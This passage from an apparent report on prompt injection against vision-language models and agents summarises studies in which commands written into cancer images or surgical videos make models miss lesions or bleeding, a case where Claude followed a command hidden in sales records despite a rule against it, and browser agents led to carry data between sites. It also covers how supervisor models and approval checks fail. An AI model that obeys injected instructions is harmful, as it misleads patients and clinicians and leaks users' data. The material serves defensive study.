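| 64 × 64 | Shaded | 98.7% | 93.7–100% |

At the larger size, people could read both messages in 96% of the images, while the models almost never read the shaded one. Shrinking the image removed the thin outlines, and the models then read the shaded message about as well as people did. The models could evidently recognise the shaded letters, but not while the sharp outlines were present.

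Explaining the layers in the prompt barely helped. Several models then usually returned two messages, but the second was mostly unrelated to the shaded text. In some cases a model got a few letters right and guessed the rest. A model's own list of the text in an image can therefore be incomplete and partly invented, and QuISE uses such a list to decide what to replace.

İncidelen and colleagues studied only transcription, with one style of lettering, and did not test an attack or a defence. But many systems shrink images before a model processes them, so a text detector or a person checking the full-size image might read a different message from the one the model reads. It would be safer for a detector to check the exact copy that the model receives, and for QuISE to treat text as suspicious if either the model or the text-recognition program finds it. QuISE currently edits only text that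 the model has read and the program has located.

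## Instructions written inside images

In a 2024 experiment with medical images of cancer, GPT-4o failed to report the cancer in 22% of trials. When the researchers added a command to describe the organ as healthy, it failed in 89%. The command probably works differently from the "iPod" label that makes CLIP mistake an apple for an iPod. The model has to read the words in both cases, but it also has to treat the command as a legitimate instruction.

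Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. Text from a third party reaches the model along with the user's request, and the model acts on it as if the user had written it. An instruction attack is a prompt injection in which the text arrives inside an image.

### Commands added to cancer images

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. It used 18 images, each from a different patient with a confirmed cancer: liver scans (CT, MRI and ultrasound), photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images and microscope slides. Four models had to describe each image and fill in a template, and a physician judged whether the answer reported the lesion. The researchers excluded a fifth model, Gemini 1.5, because its built-in restrictions stopped it from processing radiology images.

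The command told the model to name the organ and state that it looked healthy. Clusmann and colleagues typed it into the prompt, wrote it in the image, or wrote it in an earlier image in the same conversation. When the command was in an image, they also tried tiny letters and dark grey letters on black, which a person could easily overlook. The table combines the results for all these versions.

| Model | Lesions missed, no command | Lesions missed, with command | Trials with command |
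|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 162 |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 162 |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 104 |

Each model also had 54 trials without a command. The trials with a command add up to 509, although the study's abstract gives the number of attacks as 594. These trials all reuse the same 18 images, so they are weaker evidence about medical images in general than 509 separate cases would be.

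The commands worked on every kind of image, but not equally well. On average, they raised the miss rate by 32 percentage points for ultrasound and endoscopy and by 61 points for microscope slides. Commands in an earlier image did less harm than other commands. Tiny or faint letters worked about as well as large, clear ones on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint letters worked less well on the Claude models, lowering the miss rate from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus missed 35% with no command, well above the 14%, so chance probably had a large effect on groups this small.

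Clusmann and colleagues tested three protections: a sentence reminding the model to follow the highest ethical standards, a supervisor, and both together. The supervisor was a second copy of the model that received the image and the first answer and had to look for malicious content. None of the protections worked for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical reminder cut the attack's success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%, still more than the 17% of lesions the model missed without a command. A weakness of the supervisor was that it received the same image and therefore the same command.

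Newer models have since replaced the ones in this study. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) describe the companies' latest models. The study's miss rates are therefore a poor guide to current products, but the experiment is still useful for working out why such attacks succeed.

### Why shared concepts are not necessary

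Text-only language models also follow commands hidden in documents. They have no multimodal neurons, so this failure does not require a concept shared between pictures and words.

In Clusmann and colleagues' experiment, typing the command into the prompt also did harm in almost all cases, except with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the typed command was part of the user's own message. Nothing available to the model showed that someone else had put it there, so obeying it was arguably the right response.

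The security company Reco ran a test without images that avoids this problem. Claude Fable 5 was working as an assistant with access to a company's sales records, and had been explicitly instructed never to follow commands found in them. Reco hid a command in a fake internal note in one record, directing the model to look up an unrelated company's deals. The model read the command correctly and followed it.

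An instruction attack therefore has to succeed twice:

$$P(\text{obeys}) = P(\text{reads}) \times P(\text{obeys} \mid \text{reads})$$

An instruction written in an image works only if the model reads it and then follows it. The image encoder affects whether the model can read the words, while following them depends mostly on how the language model handles text from an untrusted source. If a model reads the writing in 90% of images and follows it in 60% of those, the attack succeeds in 54%. Fainter letters make the model less likely to read the instruction. Better training makes it less likely to follow the instruction, even if it reads just as well as before.

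The ethical reminder seems to have changed the second factor for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the images stayed the same. Some answers in the study said there were no pathologies and added that the model had ignored them as instructed. The researchers counted these answers as harmless. A model that writes this has recognised the text as a command and followed it anyway, much as GPT-4o warned of a collision in the robot-car experiment and then told the car to proceed.

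CLIP has no second step. If "iPod" is one of the candidate answers, reading the label is enough to produce the error.

### False findings without a command

The distinction between labels and commands is less clear in practice, because a command to call an organ healthy also contains the false finding "healthy", which might mislead a model even if it didn't follow the command. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested false findings without commands. They used 100 short videos of operations and colonoscopies, with eight tasks such as detecting bleeding or a needle left in the patient. In one condition, they added text that looked like a status line from detection software and gave a false finding, such as no bleeding. In another, they typed a similar false statement into the prompt.

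| Model | Accuracy, no false text | False statement typed | False text throughout the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL 32B | 70% | 21% | 16% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |

False statements caused about as many errors when typed as when shown in the video. The wording of the two versions differed slightly, so small differences between the last two columns mean little. But if these errors came mainly from confusing pictures with written words, the typed statements should have caused far fewer.

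Zhang and colleagues conclude instead that false text disrupts the model's perception of the scene and does not merely override its decision, which would make the error more like CLIP's. They asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before deciding whether there was bleeding. Without false text, Gemini 1.5 Pro got every step right. With it, accuracy fell to between 70% and 87% on the individual steps and to 70% on the final decision.

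The written steps are weak evidence for this, because the model had received the false finding before it wrote any of them. It could have represented the blood correctly and then described the scene to fit the text. Checking whether it did would require examining the model's internal vectors. For label attacks, at least, the training experiments by Waseda and colleagues suggest that the encoder preserves information about the object.

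### The case for a link

There is some evidence that representations matter for instruction attacks too. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) found that attacks tended to succeed more often when a text and an image of that text had more similar vectors. However, the vectors came from separate embedding models, not from the models under attack.

Legibility could explain this result. Clear writing is easier for an embedding model to match with the typed text and for the attacked model to read. The similarity would then track the first factor in the equation above and be little evidence about the second. Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues found that models that read text better were more susceptible to commands in images, which fits this explanation.

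This also differs from the sharing that OpenAI proposed for the apple, which is between a word and the thing it names. Here the similarity is between a picture of some words and the same words typed. A command such as "ignore the user's request" doesn't name an object, so it is hard to see what a multimodal neuron would contribute.

### How well current agents resist

Hidden commands are a more pressing problem for agents that operate a computer than for medical chatbots, because the agents can act on them. Many of these agents work from screenshots, so they receive on-screen text as an image. Browser agents may also receive a page's underlying text, so browser tests measure typographic attacks less directly.

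Anthropic's 2026 results show a large improvement. In February, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, according to the news site VentureBeat. With up to 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted every attack.

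If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would succeed within 20 attempts about 98% of the time. The much lower success rate after 200 attempts suggests that the model consistently resisted some attacks and was reliably vulnerable to others. The average success rate for single attempts can hide this difference, and an attacker only needs to find one attack that works.

By April, the success rate of a single attack attempt in computer use had fallen to 0.43% for Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 12.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks). In browser tests without safeguards, the rate for Mythos Preview was 1 in 148.

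Claude Opus 5 followed in July. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. This is a strong result, but a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would be consistent with it even if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, and real attackers don't choose at random. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, which was not limited to images, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

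OpenAI has used automated attacks to train its models to resist malicious instructions. According to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on the October system card, GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% and GPT-6 Luna 95.80% for resisting commands hidden in material they process, which includes more than images.

Outside testers still find weaknesses. In early 2026, University of Washington researchers examined seven browsers with built-in agents and found that in four of them, a command on one web page could make the agent read data from other sites (Darinor, *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent*, 2026). Browsers have had a rule against one site reading another's data since 1995, but the agent can access all the sites at once and carry data between them. The security company PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider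 in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long business tasks.

### Protections outside the model

Limiting an agent's permissions is the most dependable protection, because it still works when the model obeys the attacker. If Reco's sales assistant had been able to open only the records of the customer it was helping, its query about the other company would have returned nothing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* describes one such limit, which restricts network access for the tool that runs code. These limits also make an agent less useful, since blocking access to a user's email to prevent leaks also prevents the agent from answering it.

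The agent can also ask the user before doing something hard to reverse, such as sending a message or making a payment. This helps only if the request shows what the agent is about to do and the user reads it. People who see dozens of these requests a day tend to approve them out of habit, so developers have an incentive to automate the decision. Claude Code now automates it by default. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Claude Code's automatic check stopped every attack in a commissioned test, but that a researcher's targeted attacks, which did not use images, then succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

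Neither measure would have helped with the cancer images, where the harm was a wrong description, not an action that could be blocked or approved. Clusmann and colleagues recommend that human experts check critical decisions. The experts would need to examine the image itself, because the model's report gives no sign that anything is missing. Looking for suspicious text may not be enough. When Zhang and colleagues disguised the false finding as a readout from surgical equipment, o4-mini-high's accuracy on videos with bleeding fell from 80% to 50%, the same as with the more conspicuous text.

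Software can also screen images for text before the model receives them. It has to distinguish commands from ordinary writing, which is difficult when scans carry labels and websites are full of legitimate instructions such as "click here to continue". Zhang and colleagues suggest monitoring the model's reasoning as well, and raising an alarm if the steps contradict the verdict. But in their own experiment, the steps and the verdict often went wrong together, and the alarm would miss those cases.

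OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* recommends combining several layers of protection, including training, isolated environments, safeguards that block harmful activity, and monitoring. Layers protect best when they fail for different reasons. A supervisor model that reads the same image can be misled by the same command, but a restriction on which files an agent can open doesn't depend on reading the image.
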